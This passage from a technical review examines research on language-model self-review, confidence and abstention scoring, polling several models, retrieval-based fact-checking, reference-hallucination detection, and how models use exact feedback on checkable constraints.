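Self-review raised both TruthfulQA scores and lowered both HotpotQA scores. (The HotpotQA scores are far higher than those of Huang and colleagues because GPT-3.5 had the relevant articles this time.) The exact-match score fell by 13.5 points, but accuracy fell by only 4.1 points when people checked 1,000 answers by hand, so most of the exact-match loss probably came from correct answers worded differently from the references. Critiques may have changed the wording of TruthfulQA answers too, which could affect those scores because they depend entirely on similarity to the references.

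The control also gave very different results in a second version of the experiment, where the model could see its earlier answers each time it wrote a new one. BLEURT was 70.1 without critiques and 72.9 with them, so more than half of the gain over a single answer occurred without critiques. On HotpotQA, accuracy fell from 80.2% to 69.7% without critiques and to 71.9% with them. Seeing earlier answers caused this drop, and the critiques may have slightly reduced it.

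Li and colleagues attribute the split between the two datasets to how often the model was right at first and how hard the questions were. On HotpotQA, critiques tended to help when most of the earlier answers were wrong and to hurt when most were right. To get more wrong answers, the researchers altered facts in the articles, collected the model's answers, and presented them as its answers to the original articles. Critiques stopped helping once about 20% of the earlier answers were right on easy questions, 30% on medium ones and 50% on hard ones. The researchers suggest that GPT-3.5 started with fewer good answers on TruthfulQA, which would leave more to fix, but they did not measure this.

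The HotpotQA pattern could have arisen even if the critiques contained no useful information. GPT-3.5 usually gave the most common answer from its earlier attempts when it had no critiques, and did so less often when it had them. Anything that pushes a model away from its most common answer will help when that answer is wrong and hurt when it is right.

### Whether caution could produce the gain

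GPT-3's original results on *TruthfulQA* show how much caution alone can raise a truthfulness score. One prompt encouraged the largest model to be truthful.

| Largest GPT-3 | True | Informative | True and informative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default prompt | 20.4% | 97.6% | 18.2% |
| Prompt encouraging truthfulness | 58.1% | 63.3% | 21.4% |

Truthfulness rose by almost 38 points, but the share of answers that were both true and informative rose by only about 3. Most of the improvement came from answers that avoided a false claim without giving useful information. BLEURT agreed with the human verdicts on 94% of the answers to the second prompt, so it would have recorded most of this gain too. A critique that made GPT-3.5 slightly more cautious could easily produce a gain of 6 points.

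Adding words such as "may" or "possibly" probably wouldn't be enough to produce the gain, since hedging did little to help the classifier that Namjoo and colleagues built. Denial is a more likely cause. If a critique leads the model to reject the premise of a question more often, its answers will look more like the true references. Many of those denials would also be correct on TruthfulQA, so part of the gain could be real. But the same habit would cause mistakes on questions where the popular belief is true.

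Li and colleagues didn't report human ratings of truth or informativeness scores on TruthfulQA, so their result could reflect better answers, more cautious answers, or both. The gain was smaller with Llama-2 7B, where BLEURT rose from 60.9 to 63.0 and ROUGE-1 didn't change.

### Self-review as a sign of confidence

Even if a model can't correct its answer, its confidence in that answer might help a user decide when not to rely on it. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (May 2026) tested this with five open models of at most 8 billion parameters. Each model's answer was the multiple-choice option whose wording it gave the highest average probability. The model then received a new prompt with the question and its answer, and had to judge whether the answer was correct. Its confidence was the probability it gave to "True".

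The study compared this with two scores that need no second prompt: the average probability of the words in the chosen option and their total probability. It evaluated each score by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance.

| AUROC | ARC-Challenge: average probability | ARC-Challenge: total probability | ARC-Challenge: self-review | TruthfulQA: average probability | TruthfulQA: total probability | TruthfulQA: self-review |
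|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-7B | 0.555 | 0.753 | 0.886 | 0.593 | 0.742 | 0.667 |
| Qwen-1.5B | 0.557 | 0.693 | 0.765 | 0.611 | 0.634 | 0.548 |
| Phi-2 | 0.547 | 0.693 | 0.759 | 0.590 | 0.659 | 0.608 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B | 0.511 | 0.533 | 0.463 | 0.614 | 0.578 | 0.494 |
| TinyLlama-1.1B | 0.484 | 0.537 | 0.525 | 0.562 | 0.503 | 0.363 |

On ARC-Challenge, a set of difficult school science questions, self-review was the best of the three signals for both Qwen models and Phi-2. On TruthfulQA, total probability did better than self-review for all five models. That comparison isn't exact, because total probability sometimes selected a different answer. TinyLlama was more confident in its wrong answers than in its right ones.

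The difference matters when confidence scores are used to choose which questions a model should answer. When Qwen-7B answered only the half of the questions on which it was most confident, measuring confidence by self-review instead of average probability cut its error rate from 36.2% to 12.1% on ARC-Challenge, but only from 39.2% to 35.1% on TruthfulQA.

A possible reason is that faulty reasoning often leaves something to notice. On a second look, a model may reach a different conclusion or find that two steps conflict. A misconception may produce no such conflict. If a model has learned that coughing stops heart attacks, the sentence will look just as plausible in a review as it did in the answer. *REIN* (2026), which studies how to combine reasoning with abstention, describes a similar problem with majority voting: it removes the errors a model is least sure of and leaves consistent errors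 that reflection tends to endorse. In a small test by Li and colleagues, a model asked to rate its understanding of a question on a scale from −5 to 5 usually chose 4 or 5, whether all ten sampled answers to the question had been right or all ten wrong. (Another model may not share the misconception, which is one reason to poll several.)

*When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* offers this only as an interpretation, because the two benchmarks differ in many other ways. It also provides little evidence about reasoning models. The only one tested, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B, could not reason before choosing an answer. It scored 27.8% on ARC-Challenge, which is close to guessing because most questions have four options, so a review had little knowledge to draw on.

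Qwen-7B's calibration error also rose with self-review. This error is the average gap between a model's confidence and how often it is right at that level of confidence. It went from 0.166 to 0.239 on ARC-Challenge and from 0.123 to 0.351 on TruthfulQA, even though AUROC improved on both.

These results are compatible because AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. Suppose a model gives 99% confidence to every right answer and 95% to every wrong one. A system that answers only when confidence is above 97% would make no mistakes, but the 95% would badly mislead a user who took it literally. A review can therefore help decide which answers to withhold, as long as someone sets the threshold using questions with known answers.

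### What a sceptical critic gains and loses

If models miss misconceptions because the answers look plausible, asking them to be more sceptical might help. Li-Chen, Lobo-Santos and colleagues tested this on six models in *Trustworthy AI Through Dual-Role Reasoning* (2025). Each model wrote a draft as a helpful assistant, then took the role of a critic in the same reply and gave a final answer. One set of critic instructions drew on psychology and told the model to look for cognitive biases and overconfidence. Others drew on legal or ethical principles, and a plain version only told the model to reflect on its draft.

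The researchers used multiple-choice TruthfulQA and 1,100 questions from BBQ, a test of social bias. BBQ gives a short passage about two people and asks a question about them, with "Cannot be determined" as one option. Some passages contain enough evidence to answer and some don't. With the psychological critic, the results for Gemma 3 27B were:

| | Draft accuracy | Final accuracy | Wrong answers fixed | Right answers broken |
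|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 67.1% | 73.2% | 75 | 25 |
| BBQ | 90.0% | 83.9% | 59 | 126 |

The critic raised the score on TruthfulQA by 6.1 points and lowered it on BBQ by 6.1. On BBQ, it changed 126 right answers to wrong ones, 122 of them to "Cannot be determined". In one example, a passage describes an unemployed neighbour with low vision and a neighbour with glasses who is an engineer at a large tech company. The question asks who works as a developer. The draft answer was the neighbour with glasses, but the critic withdrew it because an engineer isn't necessarily a developer. That objection is reasonable on a very literal reading, but it ignores the obvious inference.

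On average across the six models, the psychological critic raised TruthfulQA scores by 3.3 points and lowered BBQ scores by 1.5. Only Gemma 3 27B and DeepSeek-V3 lost more than one point on BBQ. The psychological critic's sceptical instructions seem to matter, since the plain critic corrected only 10 of Gemma 3 27B's TruthfulQA answers and made 7 correct ones wrong.

These gains show that self-review can raise a TruthfulQA score even when a model can't give a vague answer in its own words. They don't establish that the critic is good at recognising falsehoods, because the popular answers to TruthfulQA questions are often false and a general tendency to doubt them will usually raise the score. BBQ penalises the same tendency whenever the passage supports a definite answer.

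A fairer test would include questions whose obvious answer is true, such as the trivia controls in the original TruthfulQA experiments. Another option is to reverse the wording cues. The web page for *Judging by the Cover* describes 131 pairs in which the false answer has the negation, hedging or extra length. A classifier built on Llama-3.2-3B and trained on TruthfulQA scored 26.7% on these pairs, far below chance.

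Scores from different TruthfulQA experiments are also hard to compare. Gemma 3 12B's drafts were right 63% to 66% of the time in the tests by Li-Chen and colleagues, but the model scored 89% in Şenol's. Both used multiple-choice questions, so the difference presumably comes from the options or prompts. Only comparisons within one experiment give much evidence about the effect of review.

### How to score silence

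Şenol tested a procedure designed to make models decline more often. The model lists the information it needs to answer a question, rates its confidence in each item, and answers only if the average is at least 0.9. The baseline reasons step by step and always answers. Averaged over eleven models, the results on TruthfulQA were:

| | Always answers | May decline |
|---|---|---|
| Right, out of all questions | 86.9% | 78.7% |
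| Wrong, out of all questions | 13.1% | 8.9% |
| No usable answer | 0% | 12.4% |
| Right, out of questions answered | 86.9% | 89.7% |
| Not wrong, out of all questions | 86.9% | 91.1% |

The procedure looks better on the last two measures and worse on the first. It did better than declining at random, since the baseline got about 31% of the declined questions wrong, compared with 13% of all questions. But the baseline got the other 69% of the declined questions right.

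Whether this is an improvement depends on the cost of a mistake. Let a right answer earn 1 point, a wrong answer lose $c$ points, and silence earn nothing. The procedure gives up 8.2 right answers per 100 questions to avoid 4.2 wrong ones, so it comes out ahead only if

$$c > \frac{8.2}{4.2} \approx 2.$$

A wrong answer would have to do about twice as much harm as a right answer does good, which may be true of medical advice but not of trivia questions.

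Şenol also tested five models on 300 ordinary factual questions from Natural Questions, where the trade-off between removing wrong answers and losing right ones was much better. Wrong answers fell from 41.2% to 27.4%, while right answers fell only from 58.8% to 55.6%. This is probably mainly because the models made more errors to begin with, so declining a question was less likely to discard a right answer.

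The same scoring rule determines when a model should answer. If its chance of being right is $p$, answering scores $p - c(1-p)$ on average, which is positive when $p > c/(1+c)$. At $c=2$, the model should answer only when its confidence is above two-thirds. This threshold works only if the model's confidence is well calibrated, and Qwen-7B's reviews made calibration worse.

An experiment on self-review should therefore report the shares of right answers, wrong answers and abstentions separately, for both the drafts and the revisions. Changing a false answer to "I don't know" removes an error without giving the right answer, while changing a true answer to "I don't know" loses a right answer. Experimenters who want a single score should choose $c$ before seeing the results. They should also compare self-review with a method that takes less compute and declines the same number of questions,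 such as dropping the answers with the lowest total probability. On TruthfulQA, that method was a better guide than self-review for all five of the small models tested in 2026.

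## Checking factual claims with other models and retrieved sources

A model that has learned a misconception will often fail to catch it when checking its own answers, and for most factual questions no program can verify the answer exactly. The usual substitutes are other models and written sources. Other models are easier to use, but they help only if their mistakes differ from the generator's.

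### What shared errors cost

Suppose a generator answers 20% of questions falsely and a second model checks its answers. If the checker misses 20% of the false answers, 4% of all answers are undetected errors. If the checker shares most of the generator's misconceptions and misses 80% of the false answers, that figure rises to 16%.

The second checker need not be any less accurate than the first. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for two models that judge the same false claims. If they wrongly accept shares $p_1$ and $p_2$ of the claims, and $\rho$ is the correlation between their errors, the share that both accept is

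$$p_1p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}.$$

For two models that each accept 20%, this is 4% when their errors are independent and 16% when $\rho$ is 0.75.

Choosing a checker from a different developer may lower $\rho$ without much reducing the share of false claims that both models accept. Gorbett and colleagues tested this with 15 open models, using small classifiers that extract a model's verdict from its internal activations. With one type of classifier, pairing models from different families lowered the average correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted only fell from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. It ranged from 0.5% to 29% across individual pairs, so a checker's accuracy seems to matter more than its family.

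Some shared errors can be detected without knowing the right answer. Gorbett and colleagues point out that a model that labels both "61 is less than 72" and "61 is more than 72" as true must be wrong about one of them. If two models both do this, they share an error. But a model with a firm misconception will label the false statement as true and the true one as false. Those answers are consistent with each other, so this test misses the errors that matter most here.

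Retrying until the checker accepts an answer doesn't solve the problem either. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* notes that new attempts don't lower the checker's chance of accepting a wrong answer. Suppose each attempt has an 80% chance of being right and the checker accepts every right answer. About 95% of accepted answers will be right if the checker also accepts 20% of wrong answers, and about 83% if it accepts 80% of them, however many attempts the system makes.

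### Polling models on factual questions

Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) tested whether combining many model answers gives a more truthful result than taking one. Their paper, *Consensus is Not Verification*, appeared at ICML 2026 as *Truthfulness Does Not Scale Like Reasoning*. They asked five open models (4 to 235 billion parameters) yes-or-no questions from four sets: 100 from BoolQ, 100 from the commonsense test Com2Sense, 35 from Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), and 100 about events that happened after the models' training data ended. Each model answered every question 25 times, and they also pooled the answers from all five models, for 125 votes per question.

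They compared five ways of choosing an answer. The three simple ones take the majority answer, take the answer given with the highest confidence, or weight each vote by its confidence. The fourth weights each vote by how popular the model expects that answer to be. The fifth, "surprisingly popular", picks the answer that gets more votes than the voters predicted. Suppose people are asked whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. 80% say yes, but on average people predict that 92% will. "No" gets 20% of the votes instead of the predicted 8%, so the rule correctly picks it. The rule depends on a minority who know the right answer and also know that most people don't.

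No rule was consistently better than a single answer. The results for majority voting within each model were:

| Accuracy (%), one answer → majority of 25 | BoolQ | Com2Sense | Future events | HLE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 61.1 → 61.0 | – | 52.6 → 53.8 | 27.3 → 28.7 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 74.0 → 79.9 | 62.5 → 38.9 | 50.1 → 49.3 | 10.1 → 11.7 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 80.1 → 80.0 | 65.0 → 41.2 | 49.3 → 45.4 | 11.7 → 8.7 |
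| Qwen3-32B | 74.8 → 77.0 | 51.7 → 28.3 | 49.8 → 50.0 | 28.2 → 25.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 69.9 → 69.9 | 75.6 → 77.1 | 51.8 → 52.1 | 21.4 → 20.2 |

The BoolQ column is probably the best evidence, because the models knew many but far from all of the answers. Voting made almost no difference to three models and added 2 and 6 points for the other two. With only 100 questions, the margin of error on each vote is about 8 to 10 points, so modest gains are still possible.

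The other columns are harder to interpret. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues call the questions about future events the clearest negative test, but the models scored at chance on them, and voting cannot recover knowledge that none of the models have. HLE excludes questions that leading models could answer, so shared errors on the remaining ones are unsurprising. The large losses on Com2Sense look suspicious. GPT-OSS-20B could fall from 62.5% to 38.9% only if its answers were nearly unanimous on the questions where its majority was right and almost evenly split on most of the others, so some of the loss may come from how answers were counted.

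The researchers also reversed the "surprisingly popular" rule and got 80% accuracy on HLE. Taking the opposite of each model's majority vote would have scored between 71% and 91%, so the 80% isn't evidence of hidden knowledge.

Denisov-Blanch and colleagues found stronger evidence that models can agree for reasons unrelated to the truth. They showed models random 32-character strings and told them to choose A, B, C or D. Some pairs of models still tended to make the same choices, with correlations of up to 0.35. The models were also much better at predicting how other models would vote than at judging whether an answer was correct. The researchers suggest using predicted agreement to flag questions that need to be checked against a source or by a person, rather than to choose the answer.

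### Fifteen models on Colombian law

A larger panel doesn't help much if its members share errors. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) gives the variance of the share of correct votes among $N$ equally accurate voters. From this it follows that they steady a vote about as well as

$$\frac{N}{1+(N-1)\rho}$$

independent voters. With a correlation of 0.5, fifteen models are worth about 1.9 independent ones, and no number of models is worth more than two.

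In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models 305 multiple-choice questions with four options each. A majority vote was right on 84.3% of them, while the best single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was right on 90.5%. When several models got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

Majority voting beat 11 of the 15 models and scored about 10 points above their average, so it would be a reasonable choice for someone who didn't know which model was best. Manrique and colleagues conclude that voting does not help, which is true for someone who already knows the best model.

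At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, which the researchers take to mean that the models collectively "know" the answers but voting can't recover them. The figure doesn't show this, because fifteen random guesses among four options would include at least one right answer 98.7% of the time.

Some of the hardest questions also needed information the models didn't have. Two were about Resolution 368 of 2014 but didn't include its text, and another depended on a 2024 Constitutional Court ruling that was probably too recent to be in the models' training data. Giving the models these documents could help them answer such questions, but adding more votes can't.

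### When agreement is good evidence

Agreement between models works much better on competition maths. In *LLMs as a Jury*, Liu (2026) had Qwen3-235B write 12 solutions to each problem and compared ways of picking one. One way used a "jury" of four models from different developers, including Qwen3-235B. Each model solved the problem once without seeing the 12 solutions, and Liu picked a solution based on the jury's most common answer.

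| | Majority of Qwen's 12 answers | Jury of four models | All four jurors give the same wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (30 problems) | 36.7% | 56.7% | 0% |
| OlympiadBench | 65.4% | 72.6% | 4.0% |
| MATH-500 | 95.2% | 96.6% | 0.4% |
| GPQA | 33.3% | 35.9% | 3.0% |
| MMLU-Pro | 43.8% | 46.2% | 14.3% |

When Qwen3-235B instead scored its own 12 solutions to the AIME problems, it picked a correct one only 30.0% of the time. A vote over 32 of its answers reached 43.3%, still below the 70.0% from taking the jury's own most common answer.

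Liu's explanation is that wrong answers in maths tend to differ from one another, while right answers match. An AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so models that make different mistakes will rarely give the same number, and two matching right answers out of four can win the vote. On a yes-or-no question, all wrong answers are the same, which makes such questions the least favourable case for polling in this respect, although Denisov-Blanch and colleagues regard them as the most favourable.

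Different models sometimes make the same maths errors, though. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues found that when several models got a question from the MATH dataset wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 53% of the time. Shared errors are rare on MATH-500 mainly because strong models seldom get its questions wrong.

Liu describes shared errors as nearly absent in maths and more common in science, but the four jurors shared a wrong answer slightly more often on OlympiadBench than on GPQA. Users can learn more from how often a unanimous jury was right, which was 99.5% of the time on MATH-500, 76.9% on GPQA and 70.2% on MMLU-Pro. The GPQA figure rests on only about 26 questions. The scores on GPQA and MMLU-Pro are also oddly low for models this strong, possibly because the grader misread correct answers. If so, some of the shared errors may have been correct answers that all four jurors agreed on.

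The jury and the Colombian vote also had different baselines. Liu mostly compared the jury with more answers from one model, while Manrique and colleagues compared their vote with the best of 15 models. Liu acknowledges that a vote does not beat the strongest member when the jurors are very unequal, so the two results don't really conflict.

### Checking one claim at a time against a source

A source can supply a fact that none of the models know. An answer usually contains several facts, so the checker has to separate them first. Take the draft "John Gamgee built the first artificial ice rink in London in 1896". A typical system then:

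1. splits the draft into claims: Gamgee built the first artificial rink, it was in London, and it dates from 1896;
2. writes a search query for each claim and retrieves passages;
3. selects the few passages that the judge will read;
4. has a model judge whether they support the claim, contradict it or leave it open;
5. returns the verdicts and passages to the generator, which corrects the date and keeps the rest.

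*EAVer* (2026) traces this design to FacTool and SAFE. FacTool extracted claims, wrote queries, collected evidence and checked for agreement. SAFE split long answers into parts with a language model and checked the parts with web searches.

Chain-of-Verification, from 2023, also checks a draft piece by piece, but the model answers its own checking questions from memory. Huang (2026) notes in *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* that this kind of check still relies on the model's own knowledge. A later pipeline in *Precise Information Control in Long-Form Text Generation* (2025) asks each question five times and keeps a claim only if the most common answer matches it. A false claim will still pass if the model repeats the same error in all five answers. CRITIC, another early method, adds outside tools so the model can revise its draft using a search result.

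A retrieved source can be wrong or out of date. Huang gives the example of a passage that names the previous holder of an office. If the question asks who holds the office now, an answer taken from that passage is faithful to the source but false. Several passages may also be copies of one article, in which case their agreement is weak evidence, like agreement between models that learned the same mistake.

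### Errors with the right evidence in hand

A checker can find the right passage and still reach the wrong verdict by misreading it. Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (*Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*, 2026) followed the evidence for 293 claims from the search to the final verdict, using an open model with 9 billion parameters as the judge. They first made the search easy by storing only passages that human annotators had marked as relevant.

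In this set-up, a single search found all the evidence needed for 226 of the 228 claims that had evidence. More elaborate methods, such as asking follow-up questions or having a model plan the searches, used two to nine times as many model calls without a consistent gain. The system still answered "not enough information" to 34 claims that the evidence could settle, and the judge had the complete evidence for 33 of them. Of those 33, the judge gave no definite verdict on 15, and an automatic rule overturned its definite verdicts on the other 18.

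One of the 18 was a claim that Labor Day is incapable of honouring workers' contributions. According to the retrieved passage, the holiday does honour them. In its reasoning, the judge correctly concluded that the claim was false, but it entered "supported" as its verdict. No passage supported the claim, so a rule requiring at least one for that verdict changed it to "not enough information", which was also wrong. On AVeriTeC, a set of real-world claims, these rules lowered accuracy by six points, to 65.0%.

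Search mattered much more when Pavlíček and colleagues used the full collections, which included about twenty million Wikipedia passages. Accuracy fell by 17 to 29 points, and none of the more elaborate search methods recovered the loss.

Retrieving more text doesn't reliably help. In *ElementCheck* (2026), a larger pool of evidence did not reliably improve GPT-4o-mini's checking, but a second verification step over the normal ten results improved it substantially. *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (Pagadala, Rao and Ganguly, 2026) found that returning 20 search results instead of five retrieved the document containing the answer 8.6 points more often, but the estimated change in accuracy was only 0.5 points (95% interval −5.0 to 6.0).

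### Sources compared with self-critique

Measuring how much a source adds requires giving the same wrong answers to a model that can only criticise them and to one that also has a source. Pagadala and colleagues come fairly close to this comparison. They selected about 25 questions that each of two models had got wrong from memory, then added either a passage containing the decisive evidence or a neutral passage to the model's instructions. Accuracy was higher with the decisive passage, by 51.0 points for Qwen3.5 and 22.4 points for Nemotron.

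The neutral passage controls for the effect of having more text to read, so these gains come from the evidence itself. However, the experiment had no self-critique condition, and the researchers had already found the right passage, which is often the hard part. Even then, in 19 of 51 runs, Nemotron used all its attempts searching and gave no answer.

*Beyond Self-Critique* (Eze, 2026) compared VerifyAgent with a single critic modelled on Self-Refine, using the same 40 research hypotheses for both. In VerifyAgent, one copy of DeepSeek-R1-32B argues for a claim, another argues against it, and a third decides. Every supported claim must come with a quotation from a paper's abstract. The hallucination rate was 21.7% for VerifyAgent (38 usable runs) and 25.9% for the critic (34 usable runs), with p = 0.613 for the difference.

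This doesn't show that the two systems are equally good. The reported standard errors are 5.4 and 6.3 points, so the 95% interval for the difference runs from about 21 points in VerifyAgent's favour to 12 points against it. An experiment would need roughly 1,100 runs per system for an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 4.2 points, assuming results varied as much as they did here. It would need fewer if it compared the systems hypothesis by hypothesis.

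Eze lists the critic among the "literature-grounded" baselines, so even a bigger sample wouldn't show whether sources help. The comparison tests the debate and the required quotations more than access to sources. The scoring was also automatic, and it measured how well each quotation matched its claim, not whether the claim was true.

### False alarms from database lookups

References are among the easier facts to check, because databases list most published papers. Kim, Brendel and Reizinger (2026), in *HALLMARK*, built a benchmark of 2,526 real and fabricated references. Some of the fabricated ones change a word or two in a real title, and others combine real authors with an invented paper. The researchers also wrote a checking program, bibtex-updater, which compares a reference with database records according to fixed rules. On the 1,119 references in the main development set, the results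 with GPT-5.1 depended heavily on how it used the lookups:

| | Fabricated references caught | Real references wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 from memory | 83.7% | 41.1% |
| GPT-5.1 with optional searches of three databases | 96.7% | 47.8% |
| GPT-5.1 with optional use of bibtex-updater | 98.0% | 47.0% |
| GPT-5.1 shown bibtex-updater's output every time | 84.3% | 14.4% |
| bibtex-updater first, GPT-5.1 only for uncertain cases | 97.4% | 3.9% |

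Access to databases made GPT-5.1 better at catching fabrications but slightly more likely to reject real papers. Kim and colleagues found that it tended to flag a reference as soon as one lookup returned no match. This is a poor rule because every database has gaps. If three databases each lacked a different random 10% of real papers, flagging any reference missing from at least one would reject 27% of real papers. Flagging only references missing from all three would reject 0.1%, but it would also miss more fabrications, since a near copy of a real title may return a match in one of the databases.

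The last three rows use the same model and program, yet false alarm rates range from 47.0% to 3.9%. The 3.9% figure is probably optimistic, because Kim and colleagues developed bibtex-updater alongside the benchmark, and the tool's checks partly mirror the types of error in the test. They treat this result as an upper bound on performance.

False alarms matter even more outside the benchmark, where most references are real. Suppose 100 out of 10,000 references are fabricated. GPT-5.1 with optional database searches would catch about 97 of them but also flag about 4,700 real ones, so only one flag in 50 would be correct. With bibtex-updater deciding first, the system would catch about as many but flag only about 390 real ones, so one flag in five would be correct. In a loop where the generator replaces every flagged reference, using GPT-5.1 without bibtex-updater would lead it to replace nearly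 half of its real references.

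## Correct feedback and whether models act on it

A revision can fail because the checker was wrong or because the generator didn't use a correct report properly. Several experiments isolate the second cause by giving the generator feedback that is correct, or as close to correct as the researchers could make it.

### Hints from a model that has the answer

In *Feedback Friction*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had one model solve problems while another, GPT-4.1 mini, wrote feedback. GPT-4.1 mini could see the correct answer, the solver's earlier attempts and, for some tasks, a full worked solution. It had to explain which step was wrong without giving the answer away, and a filter masked the answer if it appeared in the feedback. The solver had up to ten rounds of feedback and stopped as soon as its answer matched the known correct one, so it could not replace a right answer with a wrong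 one, and accuracy could not fall.

The researchers tested three Llama models and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with and without extended reasoning. The nine tasks covered competition maths, trivia, exam questions and multiplication of five-digit numbers. Accuracy typically rose quickly for two to four rounds and then levelled off. On AIME 2024, even the best models ended 15 to 25 points below the researchers' estimate of what a model would score if it used all the feedback. On GPQA the gap was 3 to 8 points. Both versions of Claude became nearly perfect at ordinary multiplication, but no model got above 20% on a version that applied base-16 rules to the same kind of numbers.

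Hints helped much more than the bare message "The answer is wrong!" After the last round, Llama 4 Maverick solved 73.3% of the AIME problems with hints and about 46.7% without them. On GPQA, it reached 96.5% with hints and about 85.9% without.

The GPQA scores are less impressive than they look, because if the questions had their usual four options, a solver that never repeated a rejected answer would have got every question right by its fourth attempt. On two other multiple-choice sets, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues found that models kept choosing the same one or two options after being told they were wrong.

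They also had another model, o4-mini, sort the problems that Claude never solved. Depending on the dataset, it put 62.8% to 100% of them under "feedback resistance", meaning that the hints were clear and accurate but Claude didn't use them correctly. Most of the others had poor hints. Some of these percentages are based on very few problems. For example, the 85.7% for one version of Claude on GPQA is what six out of seven would give.

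"Resistance" is also a slightly misleading name, because the category can include problems the model couldn't solve, such as questions about facts it never learned.

The researchers tried two remedies on Llama 4 models. Raising the temperature a little each round, which makes outputs more random, barely helped. Scores improved more when they also generated 25 answers each time and discarded any that had already failed, but still fell short of the target. They found no clear link between getting stuck and the model's confidence, the popularity of the subject or the number of reasoning steps. Different models got stuck on different questions, and the cause remains unknown.

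*Feedback Friction* leaves out tasks such as instruction following, which would have required a model to judge the answers. *RefineBench* (2025) covers a wider range, with 1,000 problems from 11 domains and a checklist for each problem. Most models gained little from five rounds of refining their own answers, but improved substantially with guided feedback.

### Constraints that a program can check completely

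A model can still write vague or incorrect hints. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *Exact Feedback Is Not Control* by using only constraints that a program can check. After every draft, the program reported all remaining violations, and the draft passed or failed under the same rules.

The study measures joint success, which requires a draft to meet every constraint at once. Each constraint $c$ in the task's set $\mathcal{C}_x$ gives 1 if the draft $y$ satisfies it and 0 if not, and joint success is the product:

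$$J(x,y) = \prod_{c \in \mathcal{C}_x} c(y).$$

A single violation makes the product zero. The researchers used three families of constraints:

- Exact length: the text must have an exact number of words, between 10 and 500, and include three to five given words or phrases. An example would be a description of the first ice rink in exactly 120 words that mentions "Gamgee", "London" and "1876".
- Lexical: given words must appear somewhere in the text, at set positions or at the ends of sentences. For example, a 12-word sentence might need "ice" as its third word and "London" as its seventh.
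- Compositional: the text must have a set number of sentences and also avoid certain words or keep each sentence within a length range. An example would be three sentences of 10 to 15 words each.

Each family had 480 tasks, and 19 models attempted all of them, producing 27,360 trajectories. A trajectory is a first draft followed by up to eight revisions, and it ends early if a draft passes.

### One correction worked by hand

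Suppose the first draft of the ice-rink description has 131 words and leaves out "1876". Its word-count error is $d_0 = 131 - 120 = +11$. The draft fails two of the four checks, which cover the length and each required word, so $J = 0 \times 1 \times 1 \times 0 = 0$. The program reports the current length, the target length, that 11 words must be deleted, and that "1876" is missing.

Inserting "1876" adds a word, so the model has to remove 12 others. Suppose it removes 17 instead. The net change is $a_0 = -16$, and the new error is

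$$d_1 = d_0 + a_0 = 11 - 16 = -5.$$

| Draft | Words | Missing word | Requested change | Actual change | $J$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First draft | 131 | 1876 | −11 | −16 | 0 |
| Revision 1 | 115 | none | +5 | +5 | 0 |
| Revision 2 | 120 | none | – | – | 1 |

The first revision is closer to the target and has all the required words, but it scores zero, like the draft. The second revision adds exactly five words and passes. Adding seven would have made the text two words too long, and the loop would have continued.

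### Success after eight revisions

The results below are for 8 of the 19 models. Each cell shows joint success for the first draft and then after up to eight revisions.

| Joint success (%) | Exact length | Lexical | Compositional | Final mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 5.2 → 99.6 | 71.9 → 99.8 | 96.5 → 100.0 | 99.8 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 7.3 → 99.0 | 52.9 → 98.8 | 98.5 → 99.2 | 99.0 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 6.7 → 96.2 | 51.3 → 82.3 | 96.9 → 99.8 | 92.8 |
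| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.5 → 79.4 | 33.3 → 50.8 | 71.3 → 97.3 | 75.8 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 0.8 → 70.1 | 44.8 → 54.8 | 77.1 → 97.1 | 74.0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 2.3 → 88.1 | 16.0 → 42.9 | 56.9 → 86.7 | 72.6 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.8 → 30.0 | 24.6 → 40.2 | 75.0 → 97.9 | 56.0 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.2 → 1.5 | 22.7 → 24.2 | 26.0 → 26.5 | 17.4 |

The title *Exact Feedback Is Not Control* fits most of these models but hardly applies to GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, which nearly always succeeded within eight revisions. Even these two usually needed more than one correction to hit an exact word count. GPT-5.6 Sol satisfied 32.4% of the exact-length tasks within one revision, 63.0% within two and 96.0% within four.

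Later revisions helped most on exact-length tasks. Between the fourth and eighth revisions, DeepSeek V4 Flash gained 29 points on these tasks but only 1 point on lexical tasks. Many models did well on compositional tasks in their first draft, which accounted for much of their final score.

Model size was a poor guide to performance. Llama 3.1 8B did better on average than its 70B version and far better than Qwen3 32B. The comparison with Qwen3 is somewhat unfair, because the researchers switched off reasoning in the models they ran locally wherever they could. Formatting also mattered a lot. Llama 3.1 8B reached 79.0% on exact length with its own chat format but only 47.7% with a plain-text format, although the feedback was equally correct in both.

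A text can pass these checks and still be bad. When Jiang, Liu and colleagues also required Llama 3.1 70B to keep all the named entities, its exact-length success rate fell only from about 88% to 85%. It fell to 42.1% when they required an automatic measure of contradiction between neighbouring sentences not to rise. A measure that was equally likely to rise or fall would also have halved the success rate, so this drop alone doesn't show that the texts became more contradictory.

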